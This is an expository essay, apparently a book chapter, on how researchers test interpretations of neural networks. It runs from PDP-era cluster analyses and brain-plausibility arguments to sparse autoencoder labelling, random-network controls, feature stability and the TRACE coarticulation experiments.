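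Elman also ran a test that could have shown his labels to be wrong. Without retraining the network, he replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and found that the pattern for "zog" had the same relation to the other words as the pattern for "man". The network must have placed "zog" by its context, because it had learned nothing about the word itself. But even an untrained recurrent network carries traces of the preceding words, and nouns tend to follow different words from verbs, so some of the grouping might have appeared without any learning. Clustering the activity of an untrained copy of the network would have shown how much of the grouping came from learning.

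In 1990 Stephen José Hanson and David Burr reviewed this kind of work in *What Connectionist Models Learn*. They argued that connectionist models were especially valuable for studying how learning and representation affect each other. The journal printed about twenty commentaries alongside the review, including Golden's *Are connectionist models just statistical pattern classifiers?* (1990). Golden's question matters for labels because, if a network mainly summarises the statistics of its training set, a cluster of nouns may reflect the training sentences as much as the network.

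Modellers went on using such methods. In *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, Bullinaria (1994) applied four of them to one reading network. Using several methods makes it less likely that a finding is an artifact of one method, but all four describe only how activity patterns resemble one another, not how the network uses them.

Naming the property before examining the hidden units is a better safeguard. Berkeley, in *Connectionism Reconsidered*, describes a network trained to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Any network that solved these problems had to take account of each argument's main connective, such as "or" or "if … then", so it was safe to predict that this one would, and a later analysis found that it did. Berkeley concedes that the approach assumes there is a workable way to find out which properties hidden units detect, and calls this assumption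 controversial.

### Labels from the strongest examples

A dictionary with millions of features has far too many for a person to label by drawing diagrams. Researchers usually run a large amount of text through the model, collect the excerpts on which a feature is most active, and describe what those excerpts have in common. A second language model often writes the description.

The examples that activate a feature most strongly can be a poor guide to the others that activate it. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens in a collection of texts, with activations of up to 10.

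| Activation | Tokens | Names of ports |
|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 to 8 | 180 | 54 |
| Below 4 | 800 | 40 |

Only 114 of the 1,000 tokens are names of ports, although anyone who looked at just the top 20 would call this a feature for ports. If most of the rest are words like "cargo", "customs" and "container", "freight" would be a better label, and port names are merely the words that activate the feature most.

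Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a similar problem in a real model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They searched four collections of text for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early Google language model. A neuron's top sentences within one collection often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences in another collection could have a different, equally obvious theme. Each collection contains only some of the inputs that activate a neuron, so a researcher who used only one would have found a convincing label and had no reason to doubt it.

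### Turning a label into a prediction

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI developed a way to test labels on a large scale. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL from examples of its activity. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of other excerpts. Each description's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Of 307,200 neurons, only a little over 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

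This clearly improves on the cluster trees, because a wrong label can now get a low score. But predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute, so most researchers use simpler tests. In detection, a language model uses a label to predict which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in the excerpts are marked, and the language model predicts whether those words activate the feature.

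Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version of detection. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from up to 15 of the examples that activated it most strongly. A separate copy of the model then judged 100 excerpts, 50 that activated the feature at various strengths and 50 random ones that did not. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

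The score depends heavily on which excerpts are chosen. If the 50 active excerpts for the freight feature are a random sample of the 1,000, the label "ports" will match about 6 of them and almost none of the 50 inactive excerpts, which gives a score of about 0.56. If the active excerpts all come from the top 20, the same label will score nearly 1.

A label that is too broad is harder to catch. If another feature is active on Rotterdam and Amsterdam but on no other port, the label "ports" fits every excerpt that activates it. Random excerpts rarely mention ports, so the test is unlikely to include one about Singapore that would expose the mistake. The inactive half of the test would need excerpts chosen because they fit the label.

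### Starting with the label

Researchers who already know what they are looking for can train a small classifier called a probe. To find out whether a model represents parts of speech, for example, they record its activity on many words and train the probe to tell nouns from verbs and adjectives. But, as Davies and Khakzar noted, a flexible enough probe can memorise the answers.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised a control for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as type 12 and "run" as type 31. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. They then calculated

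selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random tags

Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on tags randomly assigned to each word. The gap between these accuracies, called selectivity, was 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Because this more flexible probe could learn arbitrary tags almost as well as parts of speech, its success is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

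### Labelling a network that has learned nothing

A control task changes what the probe has to learn. Researchers can also keep the same method but apply it to a network with random weights, as Sutter and colleagues did with their maps.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this control well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. The researchers replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked how the maps changed. Some methods produced completely different maps, as they should. Others, such as guided backpropagation, still outlined the object in the picture, much as a simple edge detector would, so their maps looked sensible because of the picture rather than what the classifier had learned.

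Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with several altered versions. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. A third was the model before training. As a negative control, they also fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so "dog" had a different vector each time it appeared.

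They trained autoencoders on all of these, sampled 100 features from each, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write the labels and do the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the negative control scored close to chance. The gap was wider in the small models. An earlier Anthropic study had found that such scores did separate trained from random networks, but it used a transformer with only one layer.

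The features from the random networks show why their labels scored well. One was active on the word "small", and its label mentioned adjectives describing size. Another was active on "tasks". A random network still turns each token into its own vector, which leaves a recognisable trace in later layers. An autoencoder can pick up this trace, and a language model can easily describe it. The labels are not really wrong, since they predict when the features are active, but a high score is not a sign that the network had learned a concept.

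Heap and colleagues also found a measure that does distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. They calculated the entropy of each feature's activity over different tokens, which is higher when the activity is spread over more words. A feature active only on "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one equally active on eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Some features in the trained models were active on many different words and still had labels that predicted their activity well. In the random models, labels tended to predict a feature's activity less well the more words it was active on.

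This is good evidence that training produces features that random networks lack. High entropy alone would not show this, because the negative control had high entropy too. A feature has to cover many words and also have an accurate label. Heap and colleagues therefore concluded only that an average labelling score can't show that autoencoders succeed on trained models, not that they fail.

Korznikov and colleagues left the model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder holds the feature's direction. In one version, they let each direction move only slightly from its random starting point during training, keeping the cosine between the starting and current directions at 0.8 or more. The labels for this version's features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. In another version, they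 kept the encoder's weights at their random starting values and trained only the rest. About 30% of that version's features still scored above 0.7.

The 0.88 is less damaging than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in new directions, which leaves plenty of room for learning. The versions with fully fixed parts also reconstructed the model's activity clearly less well. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves. If a new design clearly beat these baselines, that would be better evidence that it had learned something.

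### The dead salmon test

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, found some that seemed to respond. With 1,000 tests and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, about 50 regions will seem active by chance.

Méloux and colleagues took this as a warning for interpretability in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). They propose that researchers apply the same method to many randomised copies of a network and calculate

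p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

The random copies have the same design as the trained network and receive the same inputs, so their scores show how high a score the method can reach without any learning. If 4 of 100 random copies match the trained network's score, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. If 20 match it, p is about 0.21, and the result is no longer impressive.

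The researchers first tried this on linear probes for sentiment in BERT, using film reviews. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer passed the test against 100 random copies, although the later layers came closer. They then tried parts of speech, and only the middle layers passed. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the tokens, since a word like "the" is nearly always an article.

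A third experiment used Pythia's activity on place names to predict latitude and longitude. The input embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After passing through layers with random weights, they explained about 38%. The trained layers explained slightly more than the embeddings, and by the end of the network their advantage over the random layers was far too large to be due to chance. The trained model builds up some knowledge of geography beyond what its embeddings contain, but comparing it with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

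PDP modellers could have run the same test with little effort, and it would have answered the doubt about Elman's word classes. But a trained network can easily beat its random copies even when the label is wrong, as might happen if the freight feature were labelled "ports". Méloux and colleagues call the test a low bar. They also want researchers to report how uncertain an explanation is and to list the rival explanations that fit equally well.

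### Training the dictionary again

A label also depends on which features the autoencoder happened to find. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other so that the matched features were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same match whether they compared encoders or decoders, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

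Only 30% of the features were shared between dictionaries trained on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and 42% between smaller dictionaries trained on Pythia 160M. Even with nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

Features that reappeared across training runs had better labels on average, but some that appeared in only one run also had very good labels. One such feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and an unrelated label. A high labelling score therefore doesn't guarantee that another training run would produce the same feature.

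Results from 2026 vary even more widely. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three dictionaries at each of several settings and counted the features with a match in both of the other dictionaries. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) counted only features that could be uniquely matched between two dictionaries, for several models including Gemma 3.

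| Source | Model | Features that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 42% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 64 features active at a time | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 128 active | 56% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 256 active | 3% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Gemma 3 and others | 1–4% |

These figures are not directly comparable, because the matching rules, models and dictionary sizes differ. But within their own study, Paulo and Belrose found less agreement when the dictionary was larger or more features were active at once, and more agreement after longer training. Lim and colleagues also saw a large improvement with training at the setting with 64 active features. Some published instability may therefore come from dictionaries trained on too little data.

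The matches seem to be real. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary, which kept its shape but destroyed any correspondence with the other, no feature had a match above 0.7. Matched features also tended to be active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90.

Lim and colleagues could often predict, without training a second dictionary, which features would recur. Using six simple measurements from a single run, they ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% using only how often each feature was active. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction was to those of its neighbours. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, although the researchers had expected isolated directions to be the stable ones because every run would have to find them. They suggest that crowded regions may correspond to concepts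 important to the model, and that some isolated features may be accidents of the starting weights.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2. Most features were either stable, recurring in almost every run, or unstable, recurring in almost none. To compare the importance of the two kinds, the researchers removed some stable features and four times as many unstable ones, since unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more.

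The labels for stable and unstable features also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of labels for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. GPT-5 predicted whether a feature was stable from its label alone with 88% accuracy. So the features that researchers find most interesting are less likely to be accidents of one training run than the overall figures suggest.

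The unstable features rarely recur individually, but together they occupy much the same region of the model's activity in every run, so they are not pure noise either. Suppose three features in one dictionary point along three perpendicular axes. Another dictionary might have a feature that points equally between all three. Its cosine with each axis is only 0.58, too low to count as a match, although it lies in the same three-dimensional space. Two dictionaries can therefore describe the same activity accurately and still have different features to label. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had found something similar in NETtalk, where the individual weights changed from run to run but the organisation of the hidden activity did not.

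Gerasimov and colleagues also used the stable features to build better dictionaries. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new autoencoder with those most likely to recur. After brief further training, it reconstructed GPT-2's activity nearly as well as an ordinary one. This dictionary is a safer basis for labels, but it would still need the random-network control. Even in an untrained transformer, a feature for the word "small" might appear in every run, because the word has the same vector each time.

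## Plausibility as evidence: brain-like networks and sensible-looking explanations

Connectionist networks gained some of their credibility because their units and connections look a little like neurons and synapses. This resemblance can tempt people to conclude that the networks also work like brains. Similarly, a researcher who labels a freight feature "ports" may never check the label, because it sounds reasonable.

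### What the PDP group claimed

The PDP group was more careful about claiming resemblance to the brain than many of its admirers. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the first chapter of the 1986 volumes, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton wrote that their models seemed "much more closely tied to the physiology of the brain" than others, but that as cognitive scientists they liked the models mainly for psychological and computational reasons. In *The Architecture of Mind*, Rumelhart called the approach "brain-style computation" and hoped it would replace the computer as psychology's favourite metaphor.

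Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, placed connectionist models between the level of neurons and the level of the concepts people consciously use. The networks' processing is closer to the neural level, but what their units stand for is closer to the conceptual level, because nobody knew how neurons represent something like a verb and modellers had to take their units from linguistics or psychology.

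The best-known argument from the brain is about speed. Neurons work in milliseconds, about a million times more slowly than the computer components of the time. If one step takes 10 milliseconds, a one-second process has time for only 100 steps in a row. People can recognise a word or understand a simple sentence in about a second, and a program of 100 simple instructions could do neither. The brain must therefore do many things at once. McClelland and his co-authors added that people get faster when they have more clues, while a program that checks clues one by one gets slower.

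This is a strong argument for parallel processing, but it doesn't favour PDP networks over other parallel systems. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who defended the symbolic view, replied in 1988 that symbolic processes can run in parallel too. Searching a mental dictionary of 30,000 words would meet the 100-step limit if the brain checked every entry at the same time.

The group also argued that its networks respond to damage as the brain does. People usually get worse gradually as they lose neurons, as in Alzheimer's disease, whereas deleting one instruction can stop an ordinary program. PDP networks often decline gradually too, a property called graceful degradation. But any system with enough spare parts will decline gradually, whatever it computes. Small PDP networks may not, as Bullinaria and Chater found when they removed a single connection.

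### Where units and neurons differ

The 1986 volumes included much of the case against taking the networks' resemblance to the brain literally. Francis Crick and Chiko Asanuma wrote a chapter on what neuroscientists knew about the cortex. The next chapter, *Open Questions About Computation in Cerebral Cortex* (Sejnowski, 1987), covered what was still unknown.

Smolensky used Crick and Asanuma's account to compare the cortex with a typical connectionist network. Both are large systems of continuously varying quantities and store knowledge in connections that can change, but they differ in more specific ways.

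| Cerebral cortex | Connectionist network |
|---|---|
| Neurons have positions, with dense connections to their neighbours | Units have no positions, and connections are equally dense everywhere |
| Distant neurons exchange discrete signals | Units exchange continuous numbers |
| A neuron combines its inputs in intricate ways | A unit adds its inputs up |
| There are many types of signal | There is one type of signal |

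Smolensky thought it was a mistake to dismiss a model of thinking because it differed from the brain. Neuroscientists knew a great deal about how neurons are arranged but little about how their activity changes during a task. Smolensky compared this to modelling the solar system with plenty of data on the planets' coloured bands and no knowledge of Newton's laws. The defence is fair, but accepting it means that a model of reading can't gain much support from its similarities to the brain either.

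### Could a brain use backpropagation?

Crick (1989), in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, objected to backpropagation in particular. Leaving out the slopes of the units' curves, the procedure calculates each hidden unit's share of the error like this:

hidden unit's share = (error at output 1 × weight to output 1) + (error at output 2 × weight to output 2) + …

If the errors are 0.4 and −0.1 and the weights are 2 and 3, the share is (0.4 × 2) + (−0.1 × 3), or 0.5. A computer can look up all four numbers, but in a brain the errors would have to travel backwards from the output neurons, and each would have to be multiplied by the strength of a synapse on a different cell. Neurons normally send signals along their axons in the other direction, and Crick doubted that they could also send detailed errors back. *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive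 Coding Network* (2017) describes the general problem as one of locality, since a synapse can use only the information available at its own location.

Researchers have since found ways around parts of the problem. *Brain-inspired Predictive Coding Improves the Performance of Machine Challenging Tasks* (2022) describes how Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the copied weights with fixed random ones. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (2019) cites a proof that backpropagation is equivalent, under certain conditions, to contrastive Hebbian learning, a more plausible procedure. In *Biologically plausible local synaptic learning rules robustly implement deep supervised learning* (2023), rules using only local information performed about as well as backpropagation, though the researchers acknowledged that the approach they built on has trouble with deeper networks.

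This work weakens the claim that brains could not learn in anything like this way, but it doesn't show that they do. In an interview, Crick granted that parallel distributed processing was more brain-like than ordinary computing and would probably be useful, "but you can't be sure".

### Hidden units that resembled neurons

A more impressive resemblance appeared inside a network. *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations* (Andersen and Zipser, 1988) examines how monkeys locate what they see. If a monkey's eyes point 20 degrees left and an object appears 30 degrees to the right of its gaze, the object is 10 degrees to the right of where its head is facing. The brain has to combine the two angles to guide a reach.

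Andersen had recorded neurons in area 7a, part of the parietal cortex. None of them responded to a fixed position relative to the head. Instead, a typical neuron responded to a particular part of the retina, and the direction of the eyes made this response stronger or weaker:

firing rate = effect of eye position × response to position on the retina

The researchers then built a network with 100 input units for the retina and four for eye position, and used backpropagation to train it to give the object's position relative to the head. Its hidden units developed the same kind of response. Zipser had not expected this and reported that the hidden units accounted for about half the neurons in the area. These hidden units had apparent counterparts in a monkey's brain, whereas Green had complained that hidden units correspond to nothing in particular. A grant abstract on Grantome, a research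 funding database, proposed that backpropagation might be a general way to analyse how the cortex computes.

Some of the resemblance was easy to get, because the researchers had modelled the inputs on signals that neurons in area 7a carry and compared the shapes of the responses by eye. They divided the neurons that fitted their account into three types, according to how background activity changed with eye position, and each type was most common in a different version of the network. In 22% of the recorded neurons, the response peaked at one eye position, a pattern that no version of the network produced. Andersen and Zipser suggested that these cells might have another function.

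The combined response to eye position and retinal input may not need training, because the logistic curve alone can produce it. Suppose an object on the retina adds 2 to a unit's net input. If the net input was −4, the activation rises from 0.02 to 0.12. If eye position has already raised the net input to −2, the same object raises the activation from 0.12 to 0.50, nearly four times as large an increase. This would happen even if the weights were random. Andersen and Zipser examined an untrained network and found that its responses to different parts of the retina resembled those of the most complex neurons. The trained network seldom produced such complex responses, so the simpler, smoother ones are better evidence that learning made the network more like the brain.

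Andersen later helped test whether the resemblance depended on backpropagation. In *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan trained a network by reinforcement, and it too behaved like the neurons in area 7a. So the resemblance can't show that monkeys learn by backpropagation. Since two learning procedures produced this kind of response, it is more likely that the task itself favours it.

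In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete ran a larger test of the same kind of inference, using more than 11,000 networks trained to keep track of their position. Earlier studies had reported that such networks develop units like grid cells, neurons that help animals navigate. Most of the networks learned the task, but only about a tenth of those developed grid-like units, and they needed specific design choices to do it. In Slashdot's *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain*, Fiete warned that researchers must be "very circumspect" in interpreting such models.

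### The same answer by another method

Berkeley called the appeal to biology "deeply suspect" for networks trained by backpropagation, and used multiplication to show why matching behaviour can't replace that appeal. By his account, pocket calculators multiply by repeated halving and doubling. To multiply 13 by 12, a calculator would repeatedly halve the first number, ignoring remainders, to give 13, 6, 3 and 1, and double the second to give 12, 24, 48 and 96. It would then add the doubled numbers that are paired with odd ones: 12 + 48 + 96 = 156. A child using the method taught at school gets the same answer. The calculator is weakly equivalent to the child because it gives the same outputs, but not strongly equivalent because it uses a different procedure.

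Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin (2023) set out the faulty inference formally in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*. It starts from the premise that if a network works as people do, it should behave as they do. It then concludes, because the network does behave as people do, that it works as they do. This doesn't follow, just as a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained.

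A model's match to the data can still be evidence that it has the right mechanism, even though it isn't proof. Suppose we give a model a 10% chance of having the right mechanism, and models with the right mechanism match the data 90% of the time. If wrong models match 60% of the time, a match raises the 10% to only about 14%. If they match 10% of the time, a match raises it to 50%. Guest and Martin's objection is therefore most damaging where nobody has found out how often wrong models match the data.

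Many researchers consider networks trained to classify photographs the best models of how people recognise objects, partly because the networks' activity predicts brain activity. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that a network can make these predictions without recognising objects the way people do. The usual test fits weighted sums of the activity of a network's units to brain responses to some images, then predicts the responses to others. In photographs, cues such as a cat's shape and its fur appear together, so a network that relies on fur can predict the responses of a neuron that relies on shape.

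Experiments can separate cues such as shape and texture. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually called it a cat, while standard networks usually called it an elephant. Bowers and colleagues wanted more tests of this kind and argued that deep networks explained almost none of the findings from psychological research on vision.

Tal Golan and colleagues replied that deep networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, so the failure of some networks doesn't refute the rest. James DiCarlo and colleagues argued that the field needs a common way to score models, and models that can process any image, which many psychological theories cannot do. Later results on shape and texture support Golan's reply. A 22-billion-parameter vision model that Google described in 2023 chose shape over texture 87% of the time, compared with 96%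 for people. But researchers could discover the original difference between networks and people, and measure the improvement, only because someone had designed pictures in which shape and texture conflict.

Language models raise the same problem. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best ones predicted nearly all the explainable variation in brain responses to sentences. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined the data. Some earlier tests had randomly split moments from the same recording between fitting and testing. In those tests, a feature that encoded only how close together in time two moments were predicted brain activity better than the language models did. Untrained models had also scored surprisingly well, but they explained nothing beyond the length of a sentence and its position in the passage.

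### Explanations that look right

Interpretability researchers seldom defend an explanation by saying it is brain-like. An explanation is more likely to persuade people because it is simple or resembles an algorithm they already know. Rumelhart described how theorists of the mind had always borrowed from the technology around them, as when Aristotle compared memory to a wax tablet and Freud described desire in terms of hydraulics. Programmers who explain networks as circuits and algorithms may be doing the same.

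Familiar explanations can be misleading. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. But Anthropic's attribution graph showed one path estimating the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer did clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum, by turning the numbers into sine and cosine waves, a method few people would have guessed from the way humans add.

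Berkeley had reason to expect such surprises. Evolution produces workable solutions from whatever is available, such as the panda's "thumb", an enlarged wrist bone, whereas researchers learn to admire elegant proofs and programs. Berkeley therefore thought that networks might find the messy solutions of biological minds more easily than researchers would. That is optimistic, since a network's solution can be messy without resembling a mind's, but a taste for elegance can also mislead researchers when they explain networks. Training rewards a network for correct outputs, usually regardless of whether people would find its method neat.

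*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) offers a way to tell good reasons for preferring an explanation from bad ones. It distinguishes explanatory values, which are the properties researchers prize, from explanatory virtues, which are the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The virtues include accuracy, simplicity, precision (ruling out many possible results) and unification (connecting different observations).

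An explanation's familiarity to the reader could matter only through its prior probability, meaning how likely it is given what researchers already know. Researchers have found induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, in many language models and tasks, so there is good reason to expect them in the next model. Children learn to carry digits when they add, but that is a much weaker reason to expect a language model to do so.

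Simplicity is harder to judge, because there are several kinds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. One explanation can be simpler than another by one of these measures and more complex by a different one. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes an activity vector with 10 features from a dictionary of a million, and another uses 12 features from a dictionary of a thousand. Picking one item from a million takes about 20 bits of information, and picking one from a thousand takes about 10, so naming the features takes about 200 bits in the first case and 120 in the second. The first description is better by the usual sparsity penalty because it uses fewer features, but it is longer.

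Simplicity also has to be weighed against accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small change improves

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability the explanation gives to the observed data. Suppose a researcher adds an exception to save an explanation from an awkward result. If the exception improves the fit by 3 bits but takes 8 bits to state, it makes the explanation worse. They suspect that autoencoder explanations are too easy to vary, because researchers can enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features without much justification. Some features also have little effect on the model's output, so changing them costs almost nothing.

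They find that the main weakness of circuit explanations is a lack of unification. Researchers usually explain one task at a time and rarely look for general laws about which circuits a network will contain. Suppose one explanation gives each of two results an independent 50% chance, so the chance of both is 25%. A second explanation also gives each result a 50% chance, but it connects them by implying that either both occur or neither does, so the chance of both is 50%. The second explanation unifies the results even though it doesn't predict either one better.

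The framework is weakest in linking its virtues to truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this link mainly with the philosophy of science, and don't test whether simpler or more unified explanations of neural networks have turned out to be right more often. They also rate the different methods by their own judgement, and give the highest rating to compact proofs, a method that Jaburi helped to develop.

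Compact proofs, however, can test an attractive explanation. Researchers use the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Running every possible input through the network would prove its exact accuracy, but a correct explanation should allow a shorter proof of a minimum close to that accuracy.

The method has already shown that two elegant explanations were incomplete. In 2023 and 2024, two teams studied small networks that learn to combine rearrangements of a set of objects. One team explained the networks with matrices, and the other by sorting the rearrangements into subsets called cosets. Both explanations used well-known mathematics, but they contradicted each other. Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then tried to turn them into proofs of the networks' accuracy. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so checking every pair takes 14,400 runs. Neither explanation gave them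 a useful guarantee in fewer steps than that. A more complete explanation, combining parts of both, let them prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they had trained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

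## New predictions, planted answers and practical use

Compact proofs are one of several tests that are hard to pass by adjusting an explanation afterwards. Researchers can also predict a result nobody has seen, search a network for an answer someone else has hidden in it, or compare their method with a simpler one on a practical task.

### How a word could change the next sound

In 1986 McClelland and Elman published TRACE, a connectionist model of how people recognise spoken words. It has units for acoustic features, speech sounds and words. Compatible units activate each other, so the unit for "s" helps to activate the unit for "Christmas", which sends activation back to "s".

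Suppose we replace the last sound of "Christmas" with one halfway between "s" and "sh". The sound adds 0.3 to the net input of both the "s" unit and the "sh" unit. If the "Christmas" unit adds another 0.1 to the "s" unit, the model identifies the sound as "s". It identifies the same sound as "sh" at the end of "foolish", because the "foolish" unit adds to the input of the "sh" unit instead.

People hear an unclear sound as whichever sound makes a word, but a rival theory also explains this. In that theory, listeners first process the sounds without using their knowledge of words, and draw on that knowledge only when deciding what they heard. Elman and McClelland (1988), in *Cognitive Penetration of the Mechanisms of Perception*, acknowledged that TRACE could approximate the predictions of Massaro's model, which combines the evidence at this later stage. They therefore needed a case where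 the two theories made different predictions.

They found one in how listeners allow for imprecise pronunciation. The tongue is near the front of the mouth for "s" and further back for "sh". A "k" right after an "s" sounds slightly more like a "t", because the tongue hasn't moved all the way back. Listeners compensate, so they tend to hear a sound halfway between "t" and "k" as "k" after "s" and as "t" after "sh". Both sides agree that this adjustment is part of early sound processing.

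If words send activation back to sounds, then an "s" that people hear partly because they know the word "Christmas" should trigger the same adjustment. After "Christmas" with the unclear ending, people should hear "capes" more often than "tapes", and after "foolish" with the same ending, they should hear "tapes" more often. The rival theory predicts no difference. In simulations with "progress" and "abolish", TRACE produced the shift, but it was weaker than after a clear "s" or "sh".

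Elman and McClelland tested 30 students in three groups. Each group heard seven versions of a word, for example ranging from "tapes" to "capes", and identified only its first sound. The preceding word shifted their answers in the predicted direction in all three groups.

Further experiments tested other explanations for the shift. The vowels of "Spanish" and "ridiculous" might have contained traces of the missing sounds, but the vowels alone had no reliable effect. There was a hint of an effect when the unclear sound followed them, so Elman and McClelland gave "foolish" and "ridiculous" an identical artificial last syllable, and the shift remained. Listeners might also have found "Spanish gates" more sensible than "Spanish dates". Elman and McClelland tested this by flashing the words on a screen and found no support for it.

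This is much better evidence than the past-tense curve, because the modellers derived the prediction from a feature of TRACE that its rivals lacked, and the experiment could easily have failed.

### Words or sequences of sounds?

Mark Pitt and James McQueen published an alternative explanation in 1998. Some sounds follow each other more often than others, and in the words Elman and McClelland used, the more likely final sound was also the one that completed the word. A listener who had learned these patterns could restore the "s" in "Christmas" without using knowledge of the word.

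*Transitional probability, not lexical knowledge, influences compensation* (McQueen and Pitt, 1997) had already summarised the experiments. When made-up words contained sequences that favoured "s" or "sh", listeners' judgements of the next sound shifted. When real words contained balanced sequences, the judgements did not shift, although listeners still tended to report the ending that made a word. The rival theory predicts this combination.

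The simplest version of the objection doesn't explain Elman and McClelland's result with the artificial syllable, because the sounds just before the unclear ending were the same in both words. Listeners would have needed to know longer sequences, reaching back to "ridic-", which are almost the whole word. In *Lexical effects on compensation for coarticulation* (2003), Magnuson, McMurray and colleagues also found the effect when the sequences favoured one sound and the word favoured the other.

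McQueen, Jesse and Norris (2009), in *No lexical–prelexical feedback during speech perception*, traced that result to 16 practice trials. The direction of the shift depended on whether listeners had practised with real or made-up words, and the shift disappeared when they practised with both.

Luthra, Peraza-Santiago and colleagues (2021), in *Robust lexically-mediated compensation for coarticulation*, suspected that many earlier studies had used unsuitable recordings. An experiment can't detect the effect if listeners don't restore the missing sound, or if even a clear sound doesn't change how they hear the next one. After testing the candidates, the researchers kept only four of 35 for the first word and five of 32 for the second. They published their plan in advance and tested 40 listeners, who never heard a clear ending to the first word. Listeners chose "s" over "sh" 45% of the time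 when the first word implied a sound made further back in the mouth, and 38% when it implied one made further forward. A replication with 40 new listeners gave 45% and 39%. The 1988 effect was about nine percentage points.

Discarding so many recordings was reasonable, since the pretests did not measure the predicted effect. But the pretests could have favored recordings in which an earlier part happened to shift how listeners heard the next sound. In *Lexically mediated compensation for coarticulation still as elusive as a white christmash*, McQueen, Jesse and Mitterer (2023) reported evidence of an acoustic confound in the materials. In *Do They Know It's Christmash?*, Luthra, Crinnion and colleagues (2024) answered this and four other objections, and maintained that feedback is the simplest explanation of all the results.

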